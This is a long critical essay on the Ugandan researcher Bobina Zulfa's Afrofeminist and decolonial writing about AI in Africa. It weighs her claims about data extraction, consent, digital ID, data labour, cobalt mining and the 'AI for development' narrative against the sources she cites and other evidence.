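# Bobina Zulfa's Afrofeminist and decolonial views on artificial intelligence

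## Who is Bobina Zulfa, and what does Afrofeminism mean in her work?

Bobina Zulfa is a researcher who writes about data, digital rights and artificial intelligence in Africa from a feminist and decolonial standpoint. Mozilla's AI Intersections Database, an undated directory of people and groups working on AI and justice, lists her as Data and Digital Rights Researcher at Pollicy, a feminist civic technology collective in Kampala, Uganda. The artist and technologist Neema Iyer founded Pollicy, which studies how emerging technology and society affect each other, according to GenderIT's biography of Iyer. Zulfa's main claim is that companies and governments now build and buy AI in ways that take data, labour and minerals from Africa, serve aims set by people elsewhere, and leave African women out of its design. She argues this as an Afrofeminist. Afrofeminism is feminist thought built from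 the varied lives of African women, and it opposes patriarchy, racism and imperial power together.

### The four main texts

Zulfa wrote two of her four main texts with Amber Sinha, an Indian researcher on law and technology who in 2022 directed research at Pollicy's data institute. Sinha and Zulfa, in *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* (2023), diagnose what they think is wrong with AI in Africa, mostly through short case studies that rest on other people's reporting and research, and then propose principles for putting it right. The records disagree about who should have the credit. In the paper itself Sinha and Zulfa have the research and writing, Favour Borokini and Zulfa the concept, and Iyer the review. The website of AI4D, a research programme whose initials stand for "AI for development", has Zulfa and Borokini as the authors. The paper's own credits are the safer guide, since they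 separate the writing from the conceiving. (It is a little odd to find the paper in that catalogue at all, given what Zulfa later wrote about AI for development.)

In October 2023, a second joint text, *Towards Afro-feminist AI* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023), turned the longer paper into a handbook for policymakers, with questions to ask about an AI system and regulatory responses to match the answers. Sinha and Zulfa credit his Mozilla-funded project, "Knowing Without Seeing", for the handbook's standard on opaque systems, and they build on research that Sinha and others published in 2020 on how emerging economies might regulate AI in public functions. Judging by the credits, much of the regulatory scheme originated with Sinha, while the Afrofeminist framing goes back to the paper that Borokini and Zulfa conceived. Sinha and Zulfa both signed both texts, though, so it would be a mistake to attribute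 individual sentences to one of them.

Zulfa alone wrote the third text, *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data* (2024), which covers Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia. (The suggested citation treats "Bobina" as the surname, so some bibliographies file the report under B.) By gender data she means data that shows how norms and power shape people's lives, not just figures split by sex. She ran four focus groups and twelve interviews with policymakers, lawyers, journalists, human rights defenders, regulators and people in business, then sorted their responses by theme. She found that even figures split by sex were scarce and that governments barely implemented their existing data laws. A respondent in Ghana explained that when a policy does not require figures by sex, nobody can later tell whether it reached women as well as men. Zulfa acknowledges as a limitation that most respondents knew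 little about gender data or data governance, the study's two subjects, and she does not claim that the findings hold for the whole continent.

The most recent text, "Another false dawn for Africa?" (2025), began as a talk at the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa in Windhoek, Namibia, in September 2025. Zulfa writes that years of policy research through an Afrofeminist lens have left her "apprehensive" about how far AI will meet the continent's needs. She argues that unequal power has shaped Africa's part in global AI, and that people who promise development through AI have to start from that inequality. GenderIT, a site for feminist commentary on internet policy, published the article, and APC, the network that runs the site, carried it on its news page, *Stories from Africa*, on 10 November.

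### Afrofeminism, after Sylvia Tamale

Zulfa takes her idea of Afrofeminism from the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale, whose book *Decolonization and Afro-Feminism* appeared in 2020. According to Sinha and Zulfa, Afrofeminists build their own theories from "the diversity of the realities of African women". They use these theories to oppose every form of domination African women face, whether it comes from patriarchy, race, sexuality or global imperialism, and they want more than symbolic inclusion.

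Sinha and Zulfa write that much of mainstream Western feminism calls for deconstructing oppression, which means taking apart the systems that oppress women by showing that what passes for reality is only somebody's ideal. They say Afrofeminism adds reconstruction, which means reclaiming the dignity of African women, reasserting their self-determination, and moving Western knowledge and culture out of the centre.

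The claim about rebuilding is better supported than the claim about Western feminism. In her 2024 report, Zulfa credits Tamale with the language of reclaiming women's humanity, rebuilding their bodily integrity and decentring Western ways of knowing. For the claim about Western feminism, Sinha and Zulfa cite a work by Pam Papadelos on feminism and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Deconstruction in Derrida's sense is a way of reading that has been influential in some university departments. It is a poor description of the Western feminists who campaigned for the vote, wrote equal-pay laws and opened refuges, all of which involved building something. The generalisation is therefore too broad, even with the qualifier "much of".

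It also fits poorly with the sources Zulfa uses. She and Sinha draw on bell hooks, an American, to argue that reforms stretch existing structures without challenging them. When Zulfa sets out what decoloniality requires of people who govern data, she begins with *Data Feminism*, by the American scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, and then brings in Tamale. Using these sources isn't a fault, but it suggests that the division between taking apart and rebuilding lies within Western feminism.

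Zulfa's definitions shift on this point. In the 2023 definition, Afrofeminism "seeks to create its own theories"; in the 2024 one, it creates frameworks that "draw from various theories" and fit them to their context. The later wording describes her work more accurately. It is also close to what Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, said in 2022 on a panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa, where Zulfa presented a draft of the framework. According to the transcript, *Afro-feminist AI Governance; Challenges and Lessons* (2022), an audience member pointed out that most of the visible work on race and gender concerns the United States, where the two relate differently than in South Africa or Namibia, and asked how the speakers used it. Shilongo thought people often used that question as a weapon against Africans. She replied that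 Afrofeminism does not exist apart from how people in America and elsewhere understand race and feminism, and that the different perspectives inform one another.

Another questioner asked how Tamale's work could enter policy at all. Zulfa answered that it already guided almost everything she and her colleagues did. She called it "a blueprint" and added that there was not much other Afrofeminist work to draw on. Other African feminists would resist the word "blueprint". In the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), an account of a later discussion, two speakers present African feminism as a set of tools for questioning and refusing dominant stories about AI. They reject the expectation that Africans must supply neat alternatives to systems they did not design. Zulfa is less wary of that expectation. She and Sinha offer checklists, thresholds and design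 principles, which make their work more useful to a ministry and also easier to test and find inadequate.

### Decoloniality, intersectionality and Ubuntu

Three further ideas are central to these texts. The first, decoloniality, is the effort to undo ways of knowing and ruling that outlasted colonial government. Zulfa's example in the 2024 report is that as officials and researchers came to treat computational analysis as the superior way of understanding society, they demoted personal accounts and indigenous knowledge to an inferior kind of data. A census table, for instance, counts for more than what a village woman says about her own life. Zulfa wants people who govern data to give weight to both, and she makes decoloniality one of the report's six pillars of data governance. She adds that any practice of knowledge, including local knowledge, should recognize that it can be wrong and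 allow for correction.

Zulfa holds that knowledge depends on the knower's body and circumstances, which raises a problem for her own study because its respondents were professionals. They could speak about marginalised women, and some may have been marginalised women themselves, but the study still has little direct testimony from the women it argues for.

Intersectionality is the idea that inequalities such as those of sex, race and class combine to produce harms that none of them explains alone. Zulfa credits it to the American scholars Kimberlé Crenshaw and Patricia Hill Collins as well as to Tamale. Shilongo gave the Addis Ababa panel the example of a chatbot offered to victims of domestic violence in southern Africa. Many of these women share a phone with the man who abuses them, so asking the chatbot for help could put them in more danger. A developer who thought only about gender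 or only about poverty would miss this. Zulfa, who spoke next, said more generally that there is "no such thing as a universal user". An African woman may come to a system as a Black person, a woman, somebody with little money and a speaker of a language the model does not handle, all at once.

Sinha and Zulfa admit that a regulator would find this difficult to apply, because the relevant factors are many and change over time. They propose a procedure and illustrate it with platform work. Policymakers first seek out the people affected, such as content creators, and hold a dialogue in which both sides are supposed to learn. The dialogue produces themes and categories that reflect the different identities in the group, and policymakers use these to decide what counts as harm and where it falls. The process repeats and takes time. It is a reasonable answer to the problem of outsiders defining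 harm for others. But Sinha and Zulfa say only that one theme may take priority or all may count equally, "depending on the issue", and they give no rule for hard cases, such as when urban and rural creators want opposite things. Presumably the policymakers, whom they call the "meaning making class", choose.

Zulfa's 2024 report is also narrower, because it adopts a binary approach to gender for the purposes of the study. Her 2023 texts had listed sexuality among the forms of domination and sexual minorities among the groups at risk. She does not explain the change, and an intersectional account that leaves those groups out omits part of what it was meant to cover.

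Ubuntu is an African ethic, often put as "I am because you are", in which people owe duties to their community and find their own good within it. Sinha and Zulfa follow Tamale in contrasting it with the individualism of most talk about rights, and their example is Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. An international tribunal tried individuals, while Rwandans held Gacaca courts, where victims, suspects and neighbours who had witnessed the killings took part and the community decided on guilt. The Gacaca courts aimed to reconcile people and bring offenders back into the community, while the tribunal aimed to punish. The handbook omits the serious criticism of Gacaca, which mostly concerned the rights of the accused. In the longer paper, Sinha and Zulfa apply Ubuntu to data, so that communities would govern data together, keep ultimate ownership of it and know how to use it.

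The analogy is attractive but I am not sure how far it stretches, one might say on the handbook's own example.

It is hard to say which community would own the records of a mobile-money company's customers in several countries. Those customers are not tied together like the members of a Rwandan village, which had known borders and whose members had seen the crime.

Shilongo raised a different difficulty at the Addis Ababa panel, saying that women somehow get lost whenever people talk about Ubuntu. In Namibia, conservation planners tied a scheme for governing shared resources to Ubuntu and later realised that only men were benefiting. For Afrofeminists this objection is more damaging than any complaint from a Western liberal, because a community can govern its data collectively and still shut women out. Sinha partly addressed this when he answered a related question on the same panel, saying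 he would put the individual first where collective and individual choice conflict. That protects a woman from her own community's decisions, but it also concedes a good deal to the individualism that the two writers criticise elsewhere.

### What Zulfa took from Pollicy's earlier work

Pollicy's earlier work on data and African women, *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (2021), supplied several of Zulfa's starting points. She and Sinha cite it when they argue that designers should begin with the overlapping needs of African women, instead of building for a universal user and patching the product later. In her 2024 report, Zulfa cites it again for the view that bias and power enter data early, through study design, sampling and the way researchers collect answers, so no dataset is free of prejudice. She also draws on it for feminist research methods, which look for the root causes of inequality.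 Her own examples include oral history and digital ethnography.

Also in 2021, Pollicy launched a three-part series on African women and AI because public discussion of AI in Africa had largely overlooked its effects on women. The last part, *Pivots Perseverances Pleasures* (2022), is a study of women who work in the field. It recounts that the first part mapped the structures that support or hold back AI on the continent, and that Pollicy then analysed questions of race, ethics and gender. Pollicy's *Encoded Biases* (2022) examined what technological change had meant for African women. Much of its opening evidence is about access: 250 million more men than women used the internet, and women were under-represented in technology jobs.

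A common response to figures like these is to bring more women online, into the datasets and into the profession. Zulfa supports this, and she and Sinha ask for datasets that represent African women and for more women in data science. The later texts also raise the question of the terms on which women are included and who profits once they are. One invented case in the 2023 handbook, titled "Inclusion as a trap", is about a charity that enrols refugee children in a digital education scheme.

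The two aims can conflict. Better gender data can make women visible to a health ministry that had ignored them, but a company or police force can use the same records for surveillance. Zulfa calls this the "paradox of exposure" in a passage on surveillance in her 2024 report, though most of her proposals there are for more and better data. Pollicy has continued in that direction with a handbook, *Gender Data Futures*, which it developed with women policymakers, officials, civil society groups and businesses from Uganda, Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire. The organisation i4Policy has adapted the handbook for governments.

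## What does she say AI takes from Africa, and is she right?

Zulfa makes most of her case about extraction in the longer of the two 2023 texts she wrote with Sinha. The argument begins with datafication, which means turning previously unrecorded parts of life into numbers that somebody can store and analyse. A woman who pays for a motorcycle taxi with her phone leaves a record of the time, place and fare, and enough of these records make a profile. Companies get her consent on terms she had no part in writing. A few foreign firms hold the data and the computing power needed to exploit it, so Sinha and Zulfa conclude that the wealth AI creates goes mainly to them. This is data extraction, which means collecting data for others' gain while giving the people it comes from little control or benefit. Sinha and Zulfa say the industry also takes cheap labour and minerals.

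The last step, about who gets the wealth, has the least evidence. Neither 2023 text gives a figure for what anyone earns from African data. In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa accuse northern technology companies of blocking African attempts to build AI, and their example is the advertising revenue that Google and Facebook took from South African media. That was a serious loss for newspapers, but it isn't evidence about who can build AI.

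### Why they borrow from feminist work on sexual consent

Data protection law relies heavily on consent, and in theory an agreement is legitimate when free and equal parties reach it. Feminists who studied sexual violence showed how often the parties are not equal. A woman may say yes, or not say no, because she depends on the man or fears him. Sinha and Zulfa apply this argument to data, drawing on Kovacs and Jain's *Informed consent*, a feminist study of data protection from India.

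Kovacs and Jain use sex as their model for consent because they think data about a person is closer to a part of her body than to something she owns. People whose sexual images others have shared without permission describe it as an assault, not as a data protection violation. The Indian state of Karnataka made people in home quarantine send hourly selfies with their coordinates in order to keep their bodies indoors. Treating data only as a resource, which a company can buy like any other good, hides the control over the person that comes with it.

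Sinha and Zulfa list several ways in which consent fails:

- The company writes a standard contract that the user cannot negotiate.
- Somebody coerces the user into agreeing.
- Constant requests wear people out until they stop reading.
- The language is too hard to follow.
- The choice is an illusion, because there is no way to opt out.

Kovacs and Jain supply evidence for some of this. They cite an Indian survey which found that only people with graduate-level reading skills could understand the privacy policies of Uber, Flipkart and WhatsApp, and an estimate that reading the policies of a website and its third parties takes more than 84 minutes on average. They also describe a problem not listed above that clearer forms would not fix. If a user posts a photograph with a friend, the platform can infer things about the friend, even if the friend never joined.

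The comparison with sex is a good argument about power. Coding Rights' *The Ability to Say No on the Internet* makes the same point more briefly when it says that most people who click "Agree" are simply obeying. The comparison is less useful as a guide to what should replace the present system, because a clinic does need some of its patients' data, while nobody should ever need to have sex to get something else.

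It is also unclear whether the remedy is better consent or less reliance on it. Kovacs and Jain want to repair consent. Varon and Peña (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and consent*, argue that an individualistic notion of consent helps to legitimise data extraction in digitalised anti-poverty programmes. In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa report a similar complaint that too much attention to consent has favoured American companies. Elsewhere they ask for "meaningful consent", so they seem to want both better consent and less reliance on it.

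One of Sinha and Zulfa's examples, African creators on YouTube and TikTok, does not fit the diagnosis very well. These creators cannot negotiate their contracts and, Sinha and Zulfa say, earn much less than creators elsewhere. But they earn less partly because advertisers pay less to reach African audiences, and a fairer contract would not change that.

### Period-tracking apps

Sinha and Zulfa write that most of the widely used apps for women's health fail to protect privacy, and that companies share most of the sensitive data with third parties for advertising. They cite a 2022 review in which Mozilla gave a privacy warning to 18 of 25 products. Five of the 25 were wearable devices, none of which received a warning, so 18 of the 20 apps did. The warning, though, covered privacy and security practices in general, and the reviewers worried mainly about what American police might obtain now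 that states could ban abortion. A vague privacy policy leaves a company free to share data, but it doesn't prove that the company shares most of it.

For Privacy International's *No Body's Business but Mine* (2025), researchers intercepted the web traffic of eight period trackers. In 2019 they had found some apps sending details of users' cycles to Facebook. This time they saw none doing so, although advertising and analytics companies often still received some personal or device data. The method cannot detect what a company's own servers pass on afterwards. The claim in the 2023 paper was therefore too strong for its source, and the worst of the practice seems to have declined since.

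The earlier conduct had consequences, at least in the United States. Users of Flo, a tracker with over 380 million downloads, sued its maker and the technology companies whose code ran inside the app. A jury found Meta liable on 1 August 2025, and Flo, Google and the analytics firm Flurry settled for $59.5 million in total, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. In late October 2026 the judge said he would give the settlement final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Meta may owe far more, because the users' lawyers asked for $5,000 for each Californian in the class, a request Meta contested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025).

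The class action covers only people who used the app in the United States between November 2016 and February 2019. A woman in Nairobi who entered the same details during that period gets nothing from it. This exclusion supports Sinha and Zulfa's view of unequal power better than anything in their own case study.

### Uganda's digital ID

The Ugandan case rests on much stronger research. For *Chased Away and Left to Die*, Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues (2021) drew on conversations with more than 459 people, including women and older people living in poverty, health workers and local officials. They calculated that between 23% and 33% of adults had no card, using official figures whose reliability they could not guarantee. Health workers told a pregnant woman who arrived bleeding at a health centre that they would not treat her without a card. An 88-year-old man missed a cash grant for people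 over 80 because his card understated his age by nine years.

Sinha and Zulfa are wrong about one detail, the "hefty registration fee", because the first card is free. Cioffi and colleagues found that replacing a card or correcting an error costs at least 50,000 shillings, about $14, which is roughly what a person at the extreme poverty line lives on for twenty days. Even registering for the free card cost poor people money, because they paid for transport, help with forms printed only in English, and sometimes bribes.

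A bigger problem is that Sinha and Zulfa present all this as an absence of consent. There is some coercion, since a Ugandan who would rather stay out of the database may lose access to a doctor. But most of the people in the 2021 study wanted the state to record them, and it either refused or could not read their fingerprints.

The system has grown since then, but this problem remains. Nabakooza (2026), in *NIRA register reaches 36.15 million people*, reported in September that over nine million people were still unregistered. That figure seems to include children, so it is not comparable with the 2021 estimate for adults. About 5.4 million newly printed cards had yet to reach their owners, according to The Independent (Kampala)'s *Uganda* (2026), and the registration authority had only 201 staff who dealt with the public. The authority's explanation, according to a release from the Parliament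 of Uganda, is that it had too few staff once a temporary mass-enrolment programme ended.

Three Ugandan organisations have also challenged the system in court. Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* dates their petition to 25 April 2022 and says it invokes older people's rights to health and social security. The High Court later agreed to accept a brief from three rights groups, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda court accepts brief from rights groups on digital ID case*, but it has apparently not given a final judgment.

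### Kenyan labour, Congolese cobalt and a Kenyan tax

As an example of the labour behind AI, Sinha and Zulfa cite Kenyans who labelled toxic text for Sama, an outsourcing company, so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT. Their source, Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation for *Time*, put take-home pay between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The paper quotes only the lower figure. It also leaves out the more telling $12.50 an hour that OpenAI's contracts gave Sama for the work. Sama replied that this rate also covered its overheads and other staff.

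Two further claims need correcting. The ChatGPT labellers read descriptions of abuse rather than viewing images of it, though reading them for a nine-hour shift was still distressing. And an investigation of a few dozen workers at one firm cannot show that most people who do such work are African, since the industry also employs many in India, the Philippines and Latin America. In July 2023, four of the Kenyan labellers petitioned their parliament to investigate. In a separate case, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Facebook moderators employed by Sama could sue Meta in Kenya.

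Sinha and Zulfa say the Democratic Republic of Congo meets over three-quarters of the world's cobalt needs and has about 70% of the world's cobalt mines. Official figures don't measure either share exactly. The US Geological Survey estimates that Congo mined about 68% of the world's cobalt in 2022 and 76% in 2024. Both of Sinha and Zulfa's numbers are therefore close if they refer to output, but Congo has only a little over half of known reserves.

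The paper is wrong that every lithium-ion battery contains cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which made up nearly half of the electric-car battery market in 2024, contain none. Most phone and laptop batteries do contain cobalt. The paper accurately describes some mines, where women and children dig by hand for a dollar or two a day, and UNICEF estimated in 2014 that around 40,000 children worked in mines across southern Congo. But industrial mines, many of them Chinese-owned, produce most of the country's cobalt, so "big tech imperialism" is an odd name for the trade. Electric cars also use more cobalt than phones do, so the connection with AI is fairly loose.

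In March 2024, American appeal judges upheld the dismissal of a suit that the families of Congolese child miners had brought against Apple, Google, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla. The Congolese government has had more success using its position as a cobalt producer. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, then replaced the ban with quotas that limit exports in 2026 to less than half of what the country mined in 2024.

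The tax case is the only one about getting money back. In January 2021, Kenya began taxing foreign companies' digital sales at 1.5%, hoping to raise up to 13.9 billion shillings in three years. Sinha and Zulfa accuse the International Monetary Fund of trying to exempt American giants through a global minimum tax that it dictated. The IMF did want Kenya to drop its tax, but governments had negotiated the global deal through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The part of the deal that required them to drop digital taxes was a plan to share out taxing rights, separate from the minimum tax. Kenya declined to join in 2021. In December 2024 it repealed its tax but replaced it with one that treats 10% of a foreign company's digital turnover as profit and taxes that at 30%, for an effective rate of 3% of turnover, double the old rate.

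### Is it colonialism?

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's thesis of data colonialism is that data extraction continues colonial appropriation by new means. They compare the function of the two, without claiming that using Facebook is like living under colonial rule. Colonisers treated land and people as raw material that was free to take, and invented legal and moral justifications for taking it. Companies now treat daily life the same way, with terms of service as the legal justification. On this view, colonial history helps explain why the countries that once exported rubber and copper now supply data, cheap labelling and cobalt, while the profits go elsewhere.

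Critics reply that the comparison makes colonialism sound milder than it was. Leopold's agents in the Congo took hostages and cut off hands to enforce rubber quotas, and millions of people died. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence differs but say the dispossession is comparable. Their position is consistent, but much of the moral force of the word "colonialism" comes from the violence, so a writer who sets the violence aside should not expect to keep all of it.

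The Congo loses the cobalt it exports, but a trader still has her customers after a company copies her data, and she may also get a free map and a place to advertise. Sinha and Zulfa acknowledge such benefits, so their complaint has to be that the exchange is unfair. It may well be, but to show that, they would have to estimate what each side gets, and they do not try. Their cases about labour and minerals are more convincing because the loss of a worker's health or a tonne of ore is plain.

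Sinha and Zulfa partly concede that foreigners are not the only ones extracting from Africa. They rank governments ahead of the big platforms as holders of data there, and they say that African start-ups also have power over the people whose data they hold. One of their examples is a lender whose software scores borrowers, who can neither see how it reached the score nor appeal. Uganda's ID is even harder to reconcile with the thesis. A Ugandan general called it an addition to the state's "arsenal of security weapons", according to Cioffi and colleagues, and the government paid for most of it, although the World Bank contributed at least $10 million.

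A defender could say that states which inherited colonial methods now use them on their own citizens. Varon and Peña argue roughly this when they call data extraction by digital welfare states another manifestation of colonialism. But if "colonialism" covers any powerful body that collects data about poor people, the word no longer describes anything particular to foreign technology companies. Couldry and Mejias apply their thesis to users everywhere, including Americans, so it cannot by itself explain what is different about Africa either. These objections don't apply to the more modest claim that African users, workers and treasuries bargain with these companies from a weak position and usually get poor terms.

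### Hoarded data and missing women

Sinha and Zulfa complain that companies are hoarding African data and that African women hardly appear in the datasets. They never quite reconcile these two complaints, which seem to conflict.

Both claims can be true because they concern different data. Platforms collect clicks, locations and purchases from people who are already online. Developers of speech systems or diagnostic tools need recordings in Luganda, or scans and medical records, and few organisations have paid to gather those. Sinha and Zulfa say language software serves about 1% of the world's languages. They call the expense of collecting better data a pretext, which is a little unfair because the work does cost money, but they are right that whoever pays decides whom to include.

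Sinha and Zulfa's answer to both complaints is that African women should decide what others record about them and should benefit from it. Their example is Germany's Afrozensus, which they credit with making Black people there visible and exposing a structural racism that others had dismissed as a myth. Two civil society organisations, Each One Teach One and Citizens for Europe, ran it in 2020 with federal funding. It was a voluntary online survey rather than a census. Nearly 6,000 Black, African and Afrodiasporic people completed it, out of a population usually put at over a million, and because they chose to take part, the results do not represent everyone. The survey produced evidence that the German state had not collected, and people from the community wrote the questions. Sinha and Zulfa go too far when they say the group is now better represented in German politics and the economy,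 because a survey cannot do that on its own. It also did not produce the kind of data developers could use to train a medical or speech system.

The handbook's cancer-diagnosis story is closer to AI, although Sinha and Zulfa invented it. A developer needs more varied data to make a diagnostic model work for more people. The developer explains this to the public, and enough people willingly share their data. Sinha and Zulfa class the project as harmless in itself and ask only that the developer also comply with data protection law.

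This is a good story about honesty, but the people who share their data gain no control. They cannot set the price of the finished tool or decide who may buy it, and nobody in the story promises that they will be able to use it. The story also relies on individual consent, even though medical data can reveal things about relatives who never consented. People who answer a public appeal are likely to have a phone, some education and a clinic nearby, so the women missing from the old dataset may well be missing from the new one.

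Control works as an answer when a community gathers new data for its own purposes and has the money and skill to do it, as in Germany. It would work better for the cancer project if the people who supplied the data had a continuing say over the model. The two writers hope data stewardship, in which a body manages data on behalf of the people it comes from, will give them that say. Neither example shows how to make a company or a ministry give up data it already holds.

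## Who is AI in Africa built for, and what part should African women have in building it?

In "Another false dawn for Africa?", Zulfa examines the narrative that AI will somehow lead to Africa's development, which she calls "AI for Development", or AI4D. By narratives she means the underlying stories that people use, often without noticing, to make sense of events and justify what they do. In the opening, which APC published, she writes that governments, regional bodies, donors, civil society groups and technologists have all come to accept this narrative over the last few years.

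Zulfa objects that the story leaves out Africa's unequal position in the global AI industry. She wants policymakers to start with the continent's connected crises and then ask what AI could realistically do about them.

University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that over 90% of the world's specialised AI data centres are in the United States and China, and that only about 5% of Africans with AI skills have the resources they need for advanced work. Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants*, a feminist discussion of AI in sub-Saharan Africa, says this inequality lets foreign governments, companies and donors choose which problems AI should solve. A donor that funds machine learning tends to find problems that machine learning can address. According to Bot Populi's *AI is Africa's new development mantra, but can it fix development?*, typical projects predict crop diseases in Nigeria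 or forecast drought so that aid agencies can anticipate malnutrition. These are sensible things to predict, but forecasting hunger helps feed people only if someone then pays for the food.

The word "another" in Zulfa's title refers to earlier disappointments. About twenty years ago, enthusiasts expected computer skills to transform the lives of poor Africans. Many people benefited, according to Context's *AI will have a huge impact on Africa*, but not enough to prevent the search for "yet another silver bullet". The warning is fair, but the record of those years is better than the comparison suggests. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa, Kenya's phone-payment service, had lifted 2% of the country's households out of poverty, and that its effects were larger in households headed by women. A British company developed M-Pesa with help from British aid.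 The service worked despite this unequal power, which is a problem for any strong version of Zulfa's claim.

She also overstates how much people agree. In *Artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)* (2025), Toupin and Siad sort uses of the term into five categories and call the notion contested. *Beyond digital rights*, from the British development research institute IDS, reports that Canadian and German aid agencies already stress locally created solutions. But in a companion article, IDS reports that most projects remain in a few countries that already had a digital industry, such as Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria.

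### Technochauvinism and the case for optimism

The 2025 article continues an argument from 2023, when Sinha and Zulfa criticised technochauvinism, Meredith Broussard's name for the belief that a technological solution is always the best one. Like Broussard, they said that people have become so keen to use technology for everything that they no longer demand that it be good. On the Addis Ababa panel, according to IGF's *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022), Zulfa acknowledged that AI has potential for African women. But she thought technochauvinism was more common in Africa than elsewhere, because people there readily see any new technology as progress, and she said that some anti-poverty programmes had ended up surveilling the villages they were tracking.

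She named no programme. Shilongo, speaking after her, described a tool developers had built to predict which HIV patients would not return for treatment, and worried that it would stereotype them. Shilongo had also lived through eight-hour power cuts in South Africa, and asked what a government would give up to pay for AI.

Few officials are technochauvinists in the strict sense. In its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, the main statement of the optimistic view, the African Union expects gains in farming, health care, education, finance and public services. It also accepts that these gains depend on safeguards and on investment in data, infrastructure and skills, according to *Data Curation and AI*, a July 2026 review from CIPIT, a Kenyan university research centre. The hype is more obvious at conferences. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) writes that the first Global AI Summit on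 Africa was a milestone for African perspectives but suggested that AI could cure many of the continent's problems. She thinks AI has some benefits and that governments should not let it distract them from other development needs. Zulfa could accept all of that, although she puts more weight on who sets the priorities.

The best evidence for optimism comes from individual projects. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI assistant, though patients did not report significantly better recoveries. In Ghana, which has one doctor per 10,000 patients, the start-up minoHealth AI Labs helps doctors at the largest hospital in Accra get medical results faster, according to Africa Is a Country's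 *Africa and the AI race* (2025). The Nairobi result is hard to dismiss as hype, but the assistant uses an American company's model, so the clinics depend on a supplier they cannot control. Zulfa's argument about power still applies, but it has to focus on the terms on which a useful service is provided.

### The universal user

Sinha and Zulfa say developers build for a universal user first and patch later. In practice, that user tends to read English, own a phone and have a steady connection. The young African women in UNDP's *Africa designs its AI future* ask instead for systems that work offline and with few resources.

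Language is the clearest case, but the 2023 estimate that language software serves about 1% of the world's languages is out of date. Google Translate added 110 languages in 2024, about a quarter of them African, and reached 243, or more than 3% of the world's roughly 7,000 spoken languages. But software can still handle a supported language poorly. CIPIT reports that even for Swahili, the data for training systems to detect online abuse is limited. Some of it is machine-translated or scraped from the web, and it poorly reflects dialects and the mixing of languages in one sentence. A woman in Nairobi therefore gets less protection if her attackers write in dialect or mix languages than if they write in plain English.

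Sinha and Zulfa add that only 58.8% of adult women in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2019, so many cannot use text-based services in any language. This is a reason to want more AI, since good speech systems in their own languages would help women who cannot read.

CIPIT's evidence of harm in lending comes from a simulation in which researchers gave credit-scoring models pairs of invented small businesses. Each pair had equivalent finances but different signs of the owner's gender, such as the owner's sector and networks. The models approved the female-coded businesses 37.2 percentage points less often. The simulation shows how a model can penalise women without recording their sex, by treating community savings groups or a typically female trade as signs of risk. It does not measure what African lenders do, because no real women applied for loans.

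CIPIT also cites the best-known test of the idea of a universal user, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit found that all three companies had made their systems much more accurate for darker-skinned women. This complicates the case against fixing problems afterwards, because the correction worked, though only after outsiders embarrassed the companies into making it. African women are less likely to get a correction when nobody audits the product in their country.

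### What Sinha and Zulfa ask for

Sinha and Zulfa want more African women as developers, designers and decision makers. In the handbook, they extend this to the staff who supervise and can override automated decisions. They propose affirmative action rules that favour lived experience in hiring, and funding for a wider range of scholars.

They also want the word "technologist" to cover social scientists who study technology, designers who specialise in inclusion, and critical theorists. A sociologist may well spot that a credit model treats poverty as dishonesty when the engineers have missed it. But a company could use the wider definition to report a diverse technical staff while men still wrote all the code. An audience member from India said at the IGF panel that explaining AI systems would mean little until Africa and the rest of the global South had enough engineers of their own.

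Sinha and Zulfa's proposal on procurement is more practical. They think governments are the main users of AI across much of Africa, so a purchasing team can refuse a bad system before it harms anyone. They want these teams to include people from the community the system will serve, and procurement budgets to pay for training women to evaluate AI. ECDPM's *Why gender-inclusive AI matters for Africa* proposes using public purchasing to create a market for AI products from women-led businesses. Neither measure needs a new theory of technology or, ECDPM argues, a new national strategy.

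Finally, Sinha and Zulfa ask schools to teach AI from the lower years, as a subject that draws on several disciplines. They call it elitist to assume that ordinary people cannot understand these systems. Governments, after all, learned to explain public health in plain language. The plan would take many years to produce a developer and would reach schools without electricity last.

### Defining harm with platform workers

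The procedure for defining harm, in which policymakers and affected workers talk until they agree on categories, is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose that Uganda's government wants rules for how video platforms moderate content. The steps would go roughly like this:

1. Officials look for creators through several channels, so that they do not hear only from the famous ones in Kampala.
2. They hold discussions in which creators describe their problems and officials explain what the law can do.
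3. Together they draw out themes, such as sexual abuse in the comments or the wrongful removal of videos in Luganda, and note which groups each one affects.
4. They use the themes to decide what counts as harm and who bears it.
5. They decide whether one harm should come first or all should count equally.
6. They return to the creators and revise the result.

The terms "dialogue" and "generative themes" match those of Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught adults to read by having them discuss their own circumstances. Freire wanted students and teachers to interpret the world together, so it is odd that Sinha and Zulfa call the policymakers the "meaning making class". They are also inconsistent about who runs the process. In their general description it is technologists, who know what a platform can change, but in their example it is policymakers, who can force the platform to change.

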